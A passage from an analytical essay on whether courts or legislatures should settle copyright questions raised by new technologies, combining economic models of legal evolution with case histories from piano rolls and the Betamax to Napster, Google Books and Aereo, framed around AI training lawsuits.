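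The example also depends on the rule being permanent. If the legislature could repeal it once the facts were in, the rule would be worth 1 a year on average over the first L years, and after that the legislature would keep it only if the technology was harmful. With a ten-year technology and six years of learning, the total is 26, compared with 20 for waiting and 10 for the permanent rule. A statute that expires unless Congress renews it would come close to this. But a ban can stop people from finding out whether the banned thing was harmful. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to cover the opposite case, where putting a law into effect teaches lawmakers something that waiting would not.

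When the stakes are higher, it makes sense to wait less time. If the rule gained 100 a year against a harmful technology instead of 10, and everything else stayed the same, waiting would be better only if L were below 0.08N. For a technology with a 20-year life, that is about a year and seven months, which is less time than most cases take to reach a ruling on appeal. The arithmetic also assumes that a rule works as well in year six as it would have in year one, which will not be true if Depoorter is right that people grow attached to a practice while they wait.

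Legislatures can also handle uncertainty by writing a less precise rule instead of waiting. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that waiting is worth more when the planned rule is precise, because changing circumstances make precise rules obsolete sooner. A less precise rule reduces that risk. Fair use is roughly that kind of law. Congress left most of the detail to judges, so in a sense it has already acted on AI training. But this moves the cost of working out the details onto the parties, as in Kaplow's account.

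### Why precedents might improve

Supporters of case law often also claim that it improves with time. Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, argued in 1973 that judge-made law tends towards economic efficiency because judges have reasons to promote it. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in 1977 that it would do so even if judges didn't care about efficiency. In their account, bad rules cause losses, and people who suffer losses are more likely to sue than to settle, so courts review bad rules more often than good ones.

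In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) examine a less favorable case, in which judges are biased and find it a nuisance to change the law. Their example is a dog that bites someone while off its leash. Liability should depend on how aggressive the dog is (a) and how crowded the place is (d). Each runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner should have used a leash, and so should be liable, whenever a + d is at least 1. The owner of a gentle retriever should therefore be liable for a bite in a packed playground, while the owner of a pit bull should not be liable for one deep in a forest.

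In the first case to reach an appeals court, the only issue is the dog's temperament. The judge sets a cut-off for aggression, and owners of dogs above it are liable. A later judge has to respect this precedent but can distinguish it by accepting the earlier ruling and holding that another fact also matters. The second judge adds crowding as a factor, setting one crowding threshold for gentle dogs and another for aggressive ones.

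Write A₁ for the first judge's cut-off and A₂ for the cut-off that the second judge would have chosen in the first judge's place. The first precedent gives the wrong answer in this share of cases:

½ × [A₁² + (1 − A₁)²]

After the second ruling, the share is

½ × [A₁² + (1 − A₁)²] × [A₂² + (1 − A₂)²]

The last bracketed term is never more than 1, so the second ruling can't increase the total number of errors. How much it reduces them depends on how extreme the judges are. The table shows four cases.

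| First judge's cut-off | Cut-off the second judge would have preferred | Errors under the first ruling | Errors under the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (neutral) | 0.5 (neutral) | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 (neutral) | 1 (strongly for owners) | 25% | 25%, all in favour of owners |
| 0 (strongly for victims) | 0.5 (neutral) | 50% | 25% |
| 0 (strongly for victims) | 1 (strongly for owners) | 50% | 50%, all in favour of owners |

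In the last row, the law goes from making every owner liable to making none liable, and it is wrong as often as before. But such reversals are equally likely in either direction. Averaged over all possible sequences of judges, the bias cancels out and the benefit of considering a second fact remains. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo Theorem, after Cardozo's remark that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another". It holds when changing the law takes judges little effort.

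Fair use cases can develop in the same way. A later court can accept the Ross ruling and still hold that it matters whether a system writes new text, so it doesn't have to overrule anything. That is important in the model because a judge who simply overrules a precedent replaces one bias with another without considering any new fact.

Under the theorem, the law becomes fully efficient only if every judge is unbiased, changing the law is easy, and needlessly leashing a dog does exactly as much harm as wrongly letting it run free. Otherwise an early mistake can last, because later judges build on the first precedent. Gennaioli and Shleifer expect the best results in fields that are changing but fairly apolitical, such as contract law. They think judges in very political fields are more likely to keep building on a mistake. AI copyright probably looked like the first kind of field in 2020, when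 Thomson Reuters sued Ross, but it looks less like one now that so much money depends on how courts rule.

The model counts rulings, not years, so a sequence of rulings that takes 40 years is as good as one that takes four. In the model, the law also settles only if the number of facts that matter is limited. If AI developers keep producing systems that differ in legally important ways, courts will keep adding facts and the law will never settle. That need not be a failure, as long as the rulings stay close to the systems in use.

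### What happened to the economic loss rule

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) tested the optimistic theory on real decisions. Posner and Shleifer had both helped to develop the theory. Posner first proposed that judge-made law tends towards efficiency, and Shleifer co-wrote the dog-bite model.

They chose the economic loss rule. Suppose a builder installs windows so carelessly that they leak. If the rain ruins the owner's furniture, the owner can sue the builder for negligence. If the only loss is the cost of refitting the windows, the rule bars a negligence suit, and the owner can recover only what the contract provides. The economic argument for the rule is that owners and builders can agree in advance on who bears such risks, and they know their business better than a judge does.

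The researchers looked only at construction disputes because construction was a stable industry, much the same in every state, with no significant technological change over the period. If courts can converge on a rule anywhere, they should do so there. They searched a legal database for state appeal decisions up to the end of 2005, read all 461 that fitted, the earliest from the 1970s, and recorded whether the court in each applied the rule or made an exception. They classed some exceptions, such as fraud, as generally recognised because the vast majority of states accept them. They called the others idiosyncratic because courts elsewhere had rejected them on similar facts.

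Courts applied the rule in about 63% of the decisions, made a generally recognised exception in 25% and made an idiosyncratic one in 12%. Exceptions became rarer through the 1970s and 1980s, reached their lowest point in the early 1990s and then became more common again. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. Nothing in the economics of construction explained the reversal.

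States also diverged. Among the five with the most cases, California made exceptions in 53% of its cases and New York in 16%. Exceptions were becoming rarer in California and more common in Florida. Colorado consistently let property owners sue builders for negligence over purely economic losses, while neighbouring Utah did not. Region, economic growth, how states choose judges and the judges' politics did not explain the pattern.

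The idiosyncratic exceptions may have been right on facts the researchers could not see. Other judges on the same courts were apparently not convinced, since 19% of the decisions that made an idiosyncratic exception drew a dissent, compared with 9% of those that made a generally recognised one. The evidence for the late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests, because the rise rests on part of a group of only 57 decisions and falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The rise became statistically significant when the researchers added 61 decisions in which a court accepted such an exception but found that it didn't fit the facts.

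Some of the growth in recognised exceptions came from plaintiffs alleging fraud more often as negligence claims failed. But the idiosyncratic exceptions grew because courts distinguished earlier cases and took up exceptions that other courts had already rejected. This cause of the drift is awkward for the dog-bite model, in which the law improves through distinguishing, because in construction law distinguishing also kept the law from settling.

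Experience seemed to help. Courts in states with more cases made idiosyncratic exceptions less often, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to include them than its later ones. That is mildly encouraging for AI copyright, because many of the suits are concentrated in California and New York. But experience didn't prevent the drift, since courts in four of the five busiest states made an idiosyncratic exception in the last six years of the study.

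The study has no comparison group of statutes, so it can't show that legislatures would have done better. Its findings also don't mean that the law was chaotic. Courts applied either the rule or a generally recognised exception about 88% of the time, and a builder who worked in a single state may have faced quite settled law. No court could impose one answer on all 50 states in the construction cases, so state courts spent some two decades moving towards agreement on how to treat leaking windows, then began to diverge. They were free to ignore the US Supreme Court when it endorsed the economic loss rule in a 1986 shipping case. Copyright also has an advantage here, because fair use is federal law and the Supreme Court can settle disagreements about it.

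## Piano rolls, cable television, photocopiers and video recorders

Between 1908 and 1984 the US Supreme Court heard five suits in which copyright owners tried to stop, or charge for, a new way of copying or relaying their work. Two were about cable television, and the other three were about piano rolls, photocopiers and video recorders. In every case people had been using the technology for years by the time the justices ruled.

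### Piano rolls

A player piano plays a tune from holes punched in a roll of paper. At the start of the twentieth century, US law protected sheet music against copying, but the companies that punched the rolls paid composers nothing. They had to pay only if a roll was a "copy" of the song, and a federal court in Massachusetts had ruled in 1888 that it was not. In 1901 the federal appeals court in Washington took the same view of songs recorded on phonograph cylinders, according to Rosenblatt and Singer's *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up*.

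The business relied on those rulings as it grew. In *Happy Birthday Statute of Anne*, the appeals judge McKeown (2010) cites sales of roughly 1.5 million rolls in 1902, for about 75,000 player pianos. The music publisher White-Smith took the Apollo Company to the Supreme Court and lost in 1908. The justices held that a copy had to be a record "in intelligible notation", and people don't read piano rolls the way musicians read scores. They also noted that Congress had known about player pianos and the lower courts' rulings and had not changed the statute.

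Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes voted with the others but disliked the result. He thought the law should cover anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds of a composition, and he suggested that Congress change it.

Congress did so in 1909, a year after the ruling. It could move that fast because its hearings had begun while the suit was pending. The new Act gave composers a right over mechanical copies, but with a compulsory licence attached. Once a composer had allowed one company to make rolls or records of a song, any other company could do the same for two cents a copy. McKeown explains that this also addressed a worry that Aeolian, the leading player piano company, might corner the market. The copyright scholar Paul Goldstein, whom she quotes, suspects that the justices held back because they saw the need for a finely tuned law. An injunction would have upset thousands of people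 who already owned the pianos.

The Act protected compositions but not recordings. Congress took one year to answer the question the lawsuit had raised, but another 62 to protect sound recordings, an issue on which record companies, broadcasters, musicians and jukebox makers could not agree. More than a dozen bills failed before Congress passed one in 1971.

### Cable television

Early cable companies picked up television broadcasts and sent them by wire to homes with poor reception. Broadcasters paid copyright owners for the right to "perform" films and programmes in public, but the cable companies passed them on without paying the owners anything.

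United Artists sued Fortnightly, which ran a cable system in West Virginia, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1968. The justices reasoned that people watching television at home do not perform the programmes, and that Fortnightly only did for its subscribers what they could have done with a good enough antenna. The government's lawyer had suggested a compromise, such as a compulsory licence like the one for music, but the Court said that was for Congress to decide. Justice Abe Fortas dissented, complaining that the case called "not for the judgment of Solomon but for the dexterity of Houdini" because the Court had to fit cable into a 1909 statute.

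The broadcaster CBS had a stronger argument in the second case, because Teleprompter's cable systems brought in stations from far away and so were much less like a viewer's antenna. In 1974 the Court held that the distance made no difference, which left the law roughly where the first case had put it in 1968.

Cable reached 4.7% of homes with television in the year of the Fortnightly ruling, according to the US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). By the time of Teleprompter, it reached 11.6%, or 7.7 million homes. Congress then replaced both rulings in the Copyright Act of 1976. Cable systems could relay distant stations without asking permission, but they had to pay a percentage of their gross revenue into a central fund for copyright owners. As McKeown reads the provision, Congress believed the owners should be paid but thought bargaining with every cable system separately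 would cost too much.

She suggests that Congress sometimes benefits from letting the courts go first, because legislators can watch how a dispute develops. That seems fair for cable, since legislators understood cable companies far better in 1976 than they could have in 1968. But the delay cost copyright owners money. The 1976 Act took effect in 1978, ten years after Fortnightly, when cable already served 12.5 million homes.

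### Photocopiers

Haloid, soon renamed Xerox, introduced its 914 copier in 1959 and had shipped 10,000 machines by 1962. In 1966 it estimated that Americans were making 14 billion copies a year. These figures come from *Copyright Law*, an article published by Copyright Clearance Center, which now sells photocopying licences.

The first important suit began in 1968, when Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher, sued the federal government because the National Institutes of Health and the National Library of Medicine were copying articles from its journals for researchers. The Court of Claims, which hears money claims against the government, ruled in 1973 that the copying was fair use. It weighed eight considerations, including the laws of other countries and the lack of evidence that the publisher had lost money.

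That treatment of harm drew heavy criticism. Melville Nimmer, a leading copyright scholar, argued that the court should have asked what would happen to the market for journals if every library copied as freely as these two did. The Supreme Court could have settled the argument on appeal, but in 1975 the justices split evenly and issued a one-line decision. A tie leaves the lower court's ruling in place without making it a precedent for the rest of the country.

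After seven years, the publisher had lost, and other publishers still didn't know whether they would lose too. A federal trial judge, Ferguson (1979), wrote in *Universal City Studios v. Sony Corp. of Amer* that the publisher's case had "little precedential value" because the court that decided it had confined its ruling to unusual facts.

By then Congress was finishing a general revision of copyright law that it had begun in 1955. Section 108 of the resulting 1976 Act allowed libraries to make some copies under set conditions. Copyright Clearance Center overlooks this section when it states that no provision on photocopying made it into the Act. Congress created a compulsory licence for cable but not for photocopying. Instead, it recommended that publishers find a way for people to get permission "easily, quickly, and at reasonable fees". Publishers and users set up the Copyright Clearance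 Center, which began selling licences in 1978.

Some companies bought the licence. Others, including the oil company Texaco, argued that their copying was fair use and that they owed nothing. Scientific publishers sued Texaco in 1985, in American Geophysical Union v. Texaco. Ten years later the Second Circuit ruled for the publishers, partly because Texaco could have bought a licence from the Center.

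That reason shows how much had changed since 1973, when Williams & Wilkins struggled to prove that a photocopied article cost it anything. By the 1990s publishers charged for permission, so a company that copied without paying deprived them of an identifiable fee. The argument is somewhat circular, since the copying was unfair partly because publishers charged for it, and they could charge for it only if it was not already free under fair use. The court accepted it anyway, which is why it matters so much to AI developers whether a working market for training licences exists.

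Many more companies took the licence after the ruling. The Second Circuit ruled 36 years after the 914 came out, but companies that wanted to be safe had been able to buy permission since 1978, so their practical problem had ended 17 years before the ruling.

### The studios sue Sony

Sony began marketing the Betamax, which recorded television programmes on cassettes for later viewing, in the United States in November 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). Universal and Disney sued Sony in Los Angeles a year later, seeking money and an order to stop it making and selling the machine. They may have had a commercial motive besides copyright. Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case* reports that Universal's parent, MCA, was preparing to test-market its own laserdisc system, DiscoVision.

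The studios didn't want to sue ordinary viewers for money, but they needed to show that somebody had copied their programmes. They found William Griffiths, a client of their own law firm, who agreed to be a defendant on the understanding that he would pay nothing. Griffiths had about 100 tapes. He had meant to build a library but found it too expensive and had started recording over the older ones. The studios also sent a private investigator to department stores to ask for Betamax demonstrations when he knew a Universal programme was on.

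The trial opened on 30 January 1979 and lasted five weeks. A Betamax then cost between $875 and $1,000, and a three-hour tape about $21. Only 0.5% of homes with television had a video recorder.

Each side had surveyed owners by telephone in the summer of 1978. The studios' survey found that about three-quarters of them used the machine at least half the time for "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch later. In Sony's survey, 82% said they watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83% said the machine had not affected how often they went to the cinema.

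The studios admitted that they had not yet lost any money, and 1978 had been the most profitable year in the history of Universal's cinema division. Their case rested on predictions by their executives and experts that viewers would cut out the commercials, watch tapes instead of live television, and lose interest in reruns. Ferguson noted that these predictions assumed a large share of the country's 75 million television households would buy the machine, keep buying $20 tapes, and keep the tapes for years of repeat viewing. None of the studios' experts could say in what year the harm would start, or after how many sales.

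He ruled for Sony, holding that recording free broadcasts at home for one's own use was fair use, and that Sony would not have been liable even if it weren't. He listed the questions he was leaving open, including pay television, tape swapping and recording for classroom use. He wrote that a court with a particular dispute in front of it "cannot and should not undertake the role of a government commission".

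### Selling an unlawful machine

In 1981 the Ninth Circuit reversed the trial judge. It held Sony liable for contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping other people to infringe, and told the trial court to work out a remedy. In 1982 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Americans bought about 2.3 million video recorders in 1980 and 1981 combined, and 6.1 million in the next two years, when the highest court to have ruled on the recorders considered it unlawful to sell them.

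The table puts the litigation beside the Census Bureau's ownership figures and the sales figures in the film history *The Brave New Ancillary World*.

| Year | Television homes with a video recorder (February) | Recorders sold that year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.3% | n/a | Both sides survey owners |
| 1979 | 0.5% | n/a | Trial judge rules for Sony |
| 1980 | 1.1% | 0.8 million | |
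| 1981 | 1.8% | 1.5 million | Appeals court rules for the studios |
| 1982 | 3.1% | 2.0 million | Supreme Court takes the case |
| 1983 | 5.5% | 4.1 million | Supreme Court hears argument twice |
| 1984 | 10.7% | 7.6 million | Supreme Court rules for Sony |
| 1986 | 36.0% | 12.0 million | Spending on video passes the box office |
| 1988 | 58.1% | 12.1 million | Spending on rentals alone passes the box office |

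The appeals court's ruling had in effect made everyone who taped a programme an infringer, and both sides took the problem to Congress. Some bills would simply have exempted home taping. Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, testified in favour of a different bill in April 1982. He compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler and predicted that the industry would "bleed and bleed and hemorrhage".

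The bill Valenti supported would have put a charge on recorders and blank tapes, most of them made by Japanese firms, and passed the money to the film and television industry, as Conversable Economist's *How the VCR Wiped out Movies and Television* (2014) explains. People often remember Valenti's testimony as an argument for making the machine illegal, and Schoen describes it that way in *Valenti's "Boston Strangler" Testimony*, but it was the studios' lawsuit that had asked a court to halt sales. Three years after the testimony, the Congressional Research Service reported general agreement that home taping should not be forbidden, with disagreement only over whether copyright owners should be paid for it. Congress passed neither the exemption nor the charge.

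### The Supreme Court's decision

The justices heard argument in January 1983, could not finish studying the case that term, and had the lawyers argue it again in October. On 17 January 1984, a little over seven years after the suit began, they ruled for Sony by five votes to four.

Justice Stevens (1984), in *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios*, took the central idea from patent law. A company that sells an ordinary product is not liable just because some customers use it to infringe, as long as the product has substantial lawful uses. The Betamax met that test because its main use was time-shifting, which the majority accepted as fair use and which many copyright owners didn't object to anyway. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey all testified that they had no complaint about people recording games at home.

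Stevens also argued that when a major invention changes the market for copyrighted work, courts should leave it to Congress to extend the owners' rights. He cited the piano roll case, both cable cases and Williams & Wilkins in support. The four episodes are therefore not independent of one another, because the earlier rulings were a reason for the 1984 decision.

Because of the delay, the justices decided the case on old evidence. The surveys dated from 1978, when fewer than one television home in 300 had a recorder, which had probably cost close to $1,000. By the time of the ruling, more than one in ten had one, and *Home Video and Distribution of Films* attributes the growth partly to falling prices. People who bought a cheaper machine in 1984 might have used it quite differently from the enthusiasts of 1978, but the justices could not have learned this from the trial record.

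This did little damage, because home taping never became as common as people had predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *VCR (Very Cool Revolt)* cites Nielsen figures showing that the average household with a recorder taped 10.3 programmes a month in early 1987 and 7.3 in early 1991. The Betamax was losing to VHS, a rival format that became the standard, but the Court's rule applied to any recorder with substantial lawful uses. It therefore covered machines that Sony's competitors had not yet designed when the studios sued.

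### What the studios earned

The studios made a lot of money from the video recorder, which they had tried to stop. The table compares their revenue at the start and end of the decade, using figures from *The Brave New Ancillary World* that are not adjusted for inflation.

| Source of studio revenue | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Home video | $280 million (7%) | $5.1 billion (39%) |
| US cinemas | $1.18 billion (30%) | $2.1 billion (16%) |
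| Network television | $430 million (11%) | $100 million (1%) |
| Sales to local stations | $150 million (4%) | $600 million (5%) |

Most of this money came from recorded films, which neither side's lawyers had spent much time on. In 1985 Americans spent $2.55 billion renting videos and $773 million buying them, according to Entertainment Merchants Association's *A History of Home Video and Video Game Retailing*. In 1986 the combined total was $4.38 billion, compared with $3.78 billion at the box office. Rose (1982), in *Legislation on Compensation to Copyright Owners for Home Video and Audio Recording*, had described home taping to Congress as considerably important to the industry, and the industry went on treating it that way for years. In 1986 Valenti called copying from one recorder to another "a deadly virus" and asked the Senate to require an anti-copying device in every recorder,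 according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986).

The evidence doesn't fully support the usual moral that the courts saved Hollywood from itself, because the studios were partly right about television. The networks paid them less than a quarter as much for films in 1990 as in 1980, because most viewers had already seen the films on cassette or pay cable. This looks much like the loss of interest in reruns that the studios had warned about, except that home taping was not the main cause and other income more than made up for the lower fees.

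It is also hard to know what would have happened if the studios had won. An order to stop selling recorders would presumably have delayed or killed the rental business. A charge on blank tapes might have done very little harm, and it would have brought the studios money.

The studios also wanted control over rentals. US law generally lets the buyer of a cassette rent it out without asking the copyright owner, and in 1982 the studios' allies in the Senate introduced a bill to change that for films. Video stores across the country closed for several hours in protest one Friday in October 1983. The bill died in February 1984, a month after the Sony decision. The rental market therefore depended both on that ruling and on Congress leaving the existing law alone.

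### Who won, and what Congress did next

| Technology | Last major ruling | Winner in court | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls | 1908 | Roll makers | Replaced the ruling with a compulsory licence in 1909 |
| Cable television | 1974 | Cable companies | Replaced the rulings with a compulsory licence in 1976 |
| Photocopying by government libraries | 1975 (tie) | The government | Allowed libraries some copying in 1976 |
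| Photocopying by companies | 1995 | Publishers | Left the ruling in place |
| Video recorders | 1984 | Sony | Left the ruling in place |

Copyright owners lost all five cases in the Supreme Court, counting the tie as a loss. Their one important victory was against Texaco, in a lower court, after they had set up a licence that the company could have bought. When Congress stepped in after a loss, it gave the owners payment but not the power to refuse use of their work, so they never got all they had asked the courts for.

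This fits Wilf-Townsend's suspicion that judges are reluctant to cripple an industry people have come to depend on. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the old statutes didn't cover the new machines. Holmes's opinion is some evidence for that, since he voted for the piano roll makers while saying the law ought to be different. In the Sony case, four justices were willing to rule against a product already in millions of homes, so one more vote would have changed the result.

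Copyright owners who lost in court had to get a statute through Congress, while the other side only had to block one. They got one for piano rolls when hearings were already under way, and for cable when a general revision of copyright law was nearly finished. The makers and users of video recorders only had to wait for the bills to fail.

How quickly a ruling settled matters also depended on its legal ground. The Supreme Court's holding that a piano roll was not a copy applied to every roll and every manufacturer. The rule about products with lawful uses covered every video recorder. The photocopying cases were decided entirely on fair use, so each answer depended on who was copying, for what purpose, and whether they could have paid. An oil company could learn very little from a ruling about government medical libraries, and businesses got an answer only from a second suit, which ended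 27 years after the first began. Most of the disputes over AI training also depend on fair use, so photocopying is the closest of these precedents and the least encouraging about speed.

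## File sharing, book scanning and online video

Lawsuits over copying on the internet moved at very different speeds. Record companies won an appeals court ruling against the file-sharing service Napster 14 months after they sued. Authors who sued Google for scanning library books waited ten years for an appeals court to rule that the scanning was fair use.

### Napster

Napster launched in June 1999 as free software for swapping MP3s, music files small enough to send over a home internet connection. When someone logged on, the software sent the names of the music files on their computer to Napster's servers, which added them to an index. Anyone could search the index and copy a file directly from another user's computer. The songs never passed through Napster's servers, but users relied on the index to find them.

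A&M Records and 17 other record companies sued Napster on 6 December 1999. Napster had registered its millionth user about two weeks earlier, and it claimed more than 20 million by July 2000, according to CNNMoney (2000). The research firm Media Metrix counted far fewer people using the software in US homes, 1.1 million early in 2000 and 6.7 million in August, as The Register's *Napster has huge number of users* (2000) reported.

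The record companies won a preliminary injunction on 26 July 2000, less than eight months after they sued. In *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*, the trial judge, Patel (2000), relied partly on a sample of 1,150 files, 87% of which belonged to the record companies or other copyright holders. Napster argued that it helped unknown musicians find an audience. But its list of new artists included Britney Spears and Nirvana, and excluding established acts, only 14 files in the sample were by new artists. The lawsuit had not deterred the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad, which paid $13 million for a fifth of the company in May 2000.

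The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, so Napster kept growing. Its US home audience reached 13.6 million in February 2001, twice the August figure, according to ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps*. The appeals court ruled that month.

The Ninth Circuit concluded in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) that Napster's users were infringing copyright. A Napster user who listed a song offered it to millions of strangers, whereas people who taped television programmes on a Betamax mostly watched the tapes at home. The record companies also had evidence that students who used Napster bought fewer CDs, and that free copies made it harder to start selling downloads.

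The judges in the Napster case held that a company is not liable merely because its system lets people exchange copyrighted files. They found that Napster was probably liable because it knew about particular infringing files and did nothing effective to remove them. The record industry had given it a list of more than 12,000 such files, and some were still available. The court also found that Napster was probably liable for profiting from infringement that it had the power to police.

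The case moved quickly because a party can appeal a preliminary injunction ruling without waiting for a trial. But the judges had to decide who would probably win using evidence the parties had gathered in a few months. They acknowledged that a full record might look quite different.

### Where Napster's users went

Napster could not comply with the revised injunction and shut down in July 2001. Its users had started looking for replacements a year earlier. Two days after the trial judge's order, *Napster Users Flee* (Townley, 2000) reported that people were switching to Gnutella and Freenet, networks with no owner and no central server. Copyright owners would have no company to sue, and suing users individually would be too expensive.

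Most people chose easier software. In August 2001, 6.9 million people used Kazaa, Morpheus, Grokster and similar services, while 5.5 million still used Napster, according to Stereophile's *Study*. In October, people swapped 1.81 billion files on three services that shared a network called FastTrack, which typically had about 1.3 million users online at once. Hits Daily Double's *Use of Napster Alternatives Increases Again* quotes an analyst who expected that number to pass Napster's record of 1.57 million the next month.

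The injunction stopped Napster but did much less to stop file sharing. Within about four months of the shutdown, use of replacement services was close to Napster's peak.

### Grokster and a new theory of liability

The new services did without a central index, the part of Napster's design that had mattered most in court. Grokster's software kept the index on some users' computers, while Morpheus, from a company called StreamCast, passed each search from one user's computer to the next. As a result, neither company could see which files people were copying.

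Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both companies in October 2001. This time the defendants won, in the trial court in 2003 and in the Ninth Circuit in 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service, no court had shielded a file-sharing company from a claim of music piracy before. The result followed fairly naturally from the Napster ruling, because if a company is liable for knowing about particular files and failing to block them, it can avoid liability by building a system that doesn't let it know about them.

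In June 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision. The justices held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the resulting infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses. This ground for liability, which lawyers call inducement, didn't depend on how the software worked.

There was plenty of evidence of intent. Both companies had set out to attract Napster's former users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as people copied more. A StreamCast executive had written that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that would bring publicity. By the time of the ruling, people had downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software.

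The Grokster decision came more than four years after the Napster appeal. It dealt with companies that had left evidence of what they wanted users to do, but it didn't settle whether the same software would be lawful without such evidence. Three justices thought it might well be unlawful, three thought it would be lawful, and the other three took no position.

The ruling still had a large effect. Rosenblatt and Singer report that most of the remaining services closed after the record industry's trade group sent them warning letters. LimeWire carried on, so the record companies sued it in 2006. In October 2010 a judge ordered it to shut down, and it later agreed to pay the companies $105 million. People could also use BitTorrent, which copies a file in small pieces from many users at once, but it took more technical skill and attracted fewer people.

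By then music fans had a legal alternative. Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in April 2003, selling songs for 99 cents each. It brought the store to Windows that October, making it available to most computer owners about 20 months before the Supreme Court ruled on Grokster.

### YouTube and the 1998 safe harbour

When YouTube launched in 2005, Congress had already created a safe harbour for companies that store material for their users, through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A company that removes infringing material promptly when the copyright owner complains, and meets some other conditions, doesn't have to pay damages for what its users upload. Napster had tried to use the Act and failed.

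Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued YouTube in March 2007. Viacom argued that YouTube lost its protection if it knew infringement was widespread, while YouTube argued that it had to know about particular clips. The trial judge ruled for YouTube in 2010. In 2012 the Second Circuit agreed that the law required knowledge of particular clips, but it sent the case back because it thought a jury might find that YouTube had such knowledge. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

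By YouTube's count, users uploaded six hours of video a minute in mid-2007 and 100 hours a minute in May 2013. YouTube's dealings with copyright owners had also changed. In September 2006, six months before Viacom sued, Warner Music agreed to let YouTube automatically identify its songs in users' videos, with the two companies sharing the advertising revenue. That became the model for deals with other copyright owners, who could also have matching videos blocked. YouTube maintained that it made these arrangements for business reasons and that the law didn't require them.

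Seven years before YouTube existed, Congress passed a statute setting out the conditions for protection from liability. A court still had to decide what "knowledge" meant for a site with more videos than anybody could watch, and the lawsuit lasted six years. The statute did help YouTube keep operating in the meantime, because it could follow the takedown procedure and plausibly claim protection.

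Copyright owners then asked for stricter rules. In 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that court rulings had shifted the law in favour of online services, and it suggested that Congress consider tightening the knowledge requirement. Bills that would have required services to keep infringing material from reappearing, or to use standard tools for detecting it, failed amid opposition from the technology industry. The European Union went further in 2019, adopting a directive that makes such services responsible for getting licences for what their users upload.

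### Google Books

Google announced in December 2004 that it would scan books from several large libraries and make the text searchable. It did not ask the copyright owners for permission. For books still under copyright, a search would show only a few short passages unless the owner had agreed to more. The Authors Guild sued Google in September 2005, and a group of publishers sued the next month.

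The two sides spent years trying to settle. Under a deal they announced in 2008, Google would have paid $125 million and could have sold access to millions of out-of-print books. Judge Denny Chin rejected a revised version in March 2011, when Google had already scanned more than 12 million books. Chin thought the deal would give Google rights that went far beyond the dispute, including rights over books whose copyright owners nobody could find. He wrote that Congress should decide what to do about those books.

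Judge Chin ruled in November 2013 that the scanning was fair use. By then, Google had scanned more than 20 million books. The Second Circuit agreed in October 2015, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2016. The judges accepted that Google had copied whole books, but found that a search tool served a different purpose from reading and that short passages were a poor substitute for buying a copy.

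The parties' failed settlement accounts for much of the delay. The eventual ruling was also narrower than the settlement. It protected the search tool but didn't let Google sell out-of-print books. By the time the case ended, Congress had passed no law on books whose copyright owners couldn't be found. Like a compulsory licence, the rejected settlement would have allowed uses first and paid owners afterwards. No statute let Chin impose such a scheme on authors who had not agreed to it.

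### Aereo

Aereo let people watch and record broadcast television over the internet. It kept thousands of antennas, each about the size of a small coin, and assigned one to a subscriber whenever they wanted to watch something. It then made a separate copy of the programme for each viewer. Aereo chose this cumbersome system for legal reasons. In 2008 the Second Circuit had ruled for the cable company Cablevision in a case about remote recorders that made individual copies, and Aereo hoped that judges would treat its transmissions as private.

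Broadcasters sued Aereo on 1 March 2012, about two weeks before the service opened to the public in New York. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction that July, and the Second Circuit upheld the refusal in April 2013. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in June 2014. The majority thought Aereo was too much like the cable systems that Congress had brought under copyright law in 1976, and that its antennas made a technical difference viewers would not notice.

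Aereo suspended its service three days later. It then argued that it qualified for the compulsory licence that the 1976 Act gives cable systems, but the trial judge disagreed, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November. Aereo had fewer than 80,000 subscribers at the end of 2013, and its closure affected far fewer people than Napster's.

Aereo moved quickly for much the same procedural reason as Napster. The broadcasters could immediately appeal the denial of an early injunction, so the question of law reached the Supreme Court without a trial. In both Aereo and Grokster, engineers had built a product around an earlier ruling, but the Supreme Court did not treat the design as decisive. The justices relied on evidence of intent in Grokster and on what Congress had done about an older technology in Aereo.

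### The time copyright law took to settle

Rosenblatt and Singer, who teach at New York University, measured how long the law took to settle for six technologies in the music business. They counted from when a technology was ready to become a mass medium for music, which may be years after its invention, to the last meaningful change in the law. The shortest time was eight years, for services such as YouTube. Rosenblatt's companion article for Copyright Clearance Center adds photocopying, which took 36 years.

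They conclude that the times have generally become shorter, but warn against drawing conclusions from so few examples. Part of their explanation is that copyright owners stop pressing for legal changes when their revenue moves to a newer technology. Record companies cared less about cassettes once people bought CDs, and less about downloads once people paid for streaming. So legal disputes sometimes end because the losing side stopped caring, rather than because lawmakers or judges found a good answer.

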